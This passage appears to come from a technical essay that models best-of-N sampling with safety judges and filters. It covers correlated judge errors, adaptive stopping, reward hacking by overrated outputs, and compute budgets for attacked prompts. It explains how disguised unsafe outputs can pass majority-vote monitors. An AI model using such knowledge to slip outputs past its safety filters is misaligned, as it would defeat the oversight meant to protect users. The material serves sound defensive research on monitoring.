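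None of the seven benchmarks tests safety. SPLIT maximises the rate of right answers, so it scores an unanswered prompt no better than a wrong answer. A safety planner should penalise unsafe outputs much more than refusals, which would favour stricter checks and fewer samples. A pilot must also resemble the prompts the system will receive, but attackers keep changing theirs. The pilot would need thousands of labelled unsafe outputs to confirm a false acceptance rate near 0.1%.

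### When asking more judges helps

Suppose the system asks an odd number k of judges about each output and accepts it if most of them do. Let T_k be the chance that this majority accepts a safe output, and F_k the chance that it accepts an unsafe one. After filtering, the odds of an unsafe output are proportional to F_k/T_k, so k judges make the accepted outputs less safe than one judge does exactly when

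F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

Extra judges do harm if they raise the acceptance rate of unsafe outputs by a larger factor than that of safe outputs. Iyengar proves this for the precision ceiling. With few samples, extra judges also change how often the system accepts no output.

On the attacked prompt, 10% of outputs are safe. If each judge accepts 95% of safe outputs and 5% of unsafe ones, and the judges' errors are independent, a majority of three judges accepts an unsafe output with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

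Now suppose the judges' errors are correlated. Disguised plans make up 6.25% of unsafe outputs. Each judge accepts 80% of them and rejects all other unsafe outputs, so a single judge still accepts 5% of unsafe outputs. The judges all accept the same 95% of safe outputs. A majority of three accepts 90% of disguised plans, so F_3/F_1 is 1.12, while T_3/T_1 stays at 1.

| Judges | Unsafe share of accepted outputs, independent errors | Unsafe share, correlated errors |
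|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 6% | 35% |
| 9 | 0.03% | 37% |

When the judges' errors are correlated, nine judges use nine times as much computation as one and give a worse result. Requiring all three judges to accept, instead of a majority, would lower the unsafe share in the correlated case to 23%, which is still far above the 6% that a majority of independent judges achieves.

Extra judges can help even when they increase false acceptances. In another of Iyengar's examples, a very large panel raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 47% to 60%, but it also raises the rate for right answers from 60% to 100%, because each judge is slightly more likely than not to accept a right answer. The share of accepted answers that are right therefore rises from 46% to 53%.

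Real judges can behave either way. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and compared one randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine random calls. On MATH-500, using nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones. These are increases by factors of 1.05 and 1.03, so the condition for harm holds. However, the extra calls changed the success rate by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

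On GPQA, nine judge calls lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right answers by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64. Planning with average error rates would have overstated this gain about twofold, because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. A developer deciding whether to add safety judges should therefore measure T_k and F_k separately for attacked prompts, since a page of warnings that fools one judge may well fool the others for the same reason.

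### Letting the number of samples depend on the scores

A fixed N wastes computation on prompts where an early sample is already good. *Adaptive stopping* decides after each score whether to draw again. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a classic problem called Pandora's box, in which opening each box costs c and reveals a random reward v. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best policy is to stop at the first reward that reaches a threshold t, where

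average of max(v − t, 0) = c.

At the threshold t, the expected improvement from one more draw equals the penalty for making it. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.005 per draw, t is 0.9. The system stops after ten draws on average, with an average score of 0.95. With the best fixed N, which is 13, the highest score averages only 0.93.

The distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper tail from the scores seen so far. They set the threshold high at first, to allow for error, and lower it as the estimate improves. They tested four language models and two reward models on 200 prompts. For demanding quality targets, the method matched the quality of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer samples. They measured quality with the same reward model that selected the outputs, so the result shows that the method finds a high-scoring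 output sooner, but that output could still be unsafe.

*BEACON* (2025) applies a Bayesian form of the same idea and keeps sampling while the expected gain exceeds the cost. For a given best score relative to the others, it accepts a higher cost per draw when the scores are more spread out. This makes sense if the scores are right, but if the spread comes from overrated unsafe outputs, the rule draws more samples on the prompts where sampling does the most harm. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) starts from the same trade-off between reward and generation cost. Drawing samples one at a time can also make users wait longer than drawing them all at once.

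A stopping rule can be designed to avoid reward hacking as well as save computation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and assumes that the group with the higher mean contains the right answers. If the other group has the wider spread, the method estimates N*, the number of samples at which the best wrong score catches up with the best right one, and stops there.

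The researchers tested this on mathematics and programming problems with a reward model that was especially prone to hacking. Where more sampling lowered accuracy, early stopping was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N and used much less computation. Where accuracy kept rising, stopping early had no benefit. The rule always draws at least 32 samples because its approximation is poor below that, so it can't help when N* is about 7, as in one of the earlier examples. It also requires safe outputs to score higher on average than unsafe ones. On harmful prompts, a reward model trained only on helpfulness may score the unsafe outputs higher, and the rule would then treat them as the safe group.

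A developer can also look for the best N by raising it until an extra sample stops helping. This works if true reward has a single peak as the score's percentile rises. *Whether or Where?* points out that true reward averaged over prompts can have more than one peak, for instance when easy prompts peak early and hard ones peak late. A developer would then need to tune N for each group separately.

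Computation saved on one prompt can be used on another. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) divides a shared budget among queries according to their estimated difficulty. Iyengar simulated a system for programming problems that stopped at the first accepted program and gave the unused budget to unsolved problems. This raised success by an average of 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan that matched the best fixed plan in hindsight.

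Sharing the budget this way could be a mistake for a safety filter. In the earlier mixed-traffic example, attacked prompts made up nearly all of those still unanswered after three draws, so moving computation to them would concentrate it where the filter is least reliable. It is safer to use the saved computation to check the accepted outputs more thoroughly.

### What a better reward model is worth

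If a reward model makes serious errors, halving its error ε can lower the best regret that can be guaranteed, which no number of extra samples can do. By the bounds of Huang and colleagues, no selection method can guarantee a regret below about √C × ε, so halving ε halves this limit. Best-of-N with the optimal N guarantees a regret of about (C × ε²)^(1/3), and halving ε multiplies this by (1/4)^(1/3), or 0.63.

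| With C = 10 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Guarantee for best-of-N at its best N | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| Best N for best-of-N | 100 | 159 |
| Samples for the pessimistic rule | 316 | 632 |

A developer would have to divide ε by about 2.8 to halve the guarantee for best-of-N. The more cautious selection rule gets the full benefit of a better reward model but needs twice as many samples.

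When every output is either safe or unsafe, best-of-N also gets nearly the full benefit of halving the reward model's error. At p = 0.1, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the error part of the best-of-N bound from 0.068 to 0.036, which is 54% of its earlier value. Under Sriraman and Block's win-rate bound, halving the share of misordered pairs lowers the shortfall of tuned best-of-N to about 71% of its earlier value, and no other selection rule can guarantee a much better result.

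A better verifier can also save computation when the checks are written out. Singhi and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to check solutions needed up to 16 times less computation than one that was only prompted to do so, for the same accuracy. Aouad and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns from more training data, so adding data alone may be a slow way to improve a verifier.

### A budget for one attacked prompt

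We can compare these choices for the same amount of computation using the ten-step output from the sections on tree search. Each step is safe with probability 0.8, so 10.7% of complete outputs are safe, about the same as on the attacked prompt. Let one unit be the computation needed to generate one step. Suppose each filter is as large as the generator and stores its computation from earlier steps, so that reading a step also takes one unit by the usual accounting. Generating and checking a complete output then takes 20 units with one filter, or 30 with two.

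Each filter accepts 95% of safe outputs and 5% of unsafe ones. The system currently draws up to six outputs, which takes 120 units, and returns an accepted one at random. The developer can now afford 240 units and considers three plans:

- **A larger N.** Draw 12 outputs and keep the single filter.
- **A second filter.** Draw eight outputs and require both filters to accept, assuming that their errors are independent.
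- **Step checks.** Check each step and redraw it until one passes, then run the ordinary filter on the finished output. One candidate takes 33 to 36 units on average, so the budget allows six or seven.

How well the step checks work depends on f for unfinished outputs. The table compares a good step check, which accepts 5% of unsafe steps, with a poor one, which accepts 50%. Both accept 95% of safe steps. Used alone, the poor check would be well above the 14% break-even found earlier, so the final filter is essential.

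| Plan | Returns a safe output | Returns an unsafe output | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system, 6 outputs | 42.7% | 18.7% | 38.6% |
| 12 outputs, one filter | 59.2% | 25.9% | 14.9% |
| 8 outputs, two filters | 55.3% | 1.3% | 43.4% |
| 6 outputs, good step checks and a filter | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 7 outputs, poor step checks and a filter | 82.1% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

Doubling N makes the system return more safe outputs and more unsafe ones, so the risk on this prompt rises from 19% to 26%. The second filter cuts the risk to 1.3% while returning almost as many safe outputs as the larger N does. Good step checks lower the risk further and return more safe outputs than the second filter, because they change what the system generates as well as what it accepts.

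A developer who hasn't measured f on unfinished outputs would do better with the second filter. It returns nothing 43% of the time, but a refusal is usually acceptable on an attacked prompt. With the poor step check, the system answers far more often but gives eight times as many unsafe answers.

All of these figures depend on the checks making independent errors. If the last filter instead accepts half of the unsafe outputs that the earlier check missed, the risk rises from 1.3% to 12% with two filters, from 0.7% to 7% with good step checks, and from 11% to 56% with poor ones. Two filters trained on the same data could easily share this many errors, so the developer should measure how often the second catches what the first misses before adding it.

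Most requests are not attacks, and the stronger plans take more computation on these ordinary requests too. On an ordinary prompt where 99.9% of outputs are safe, a system that stops at the first accepted output uses about 21 units with one filter, and about 33 with either two filters or step checks and a final filter. If attacks are rare, nearly all of the extra computation goes to prompts where a single filter would have been enough.
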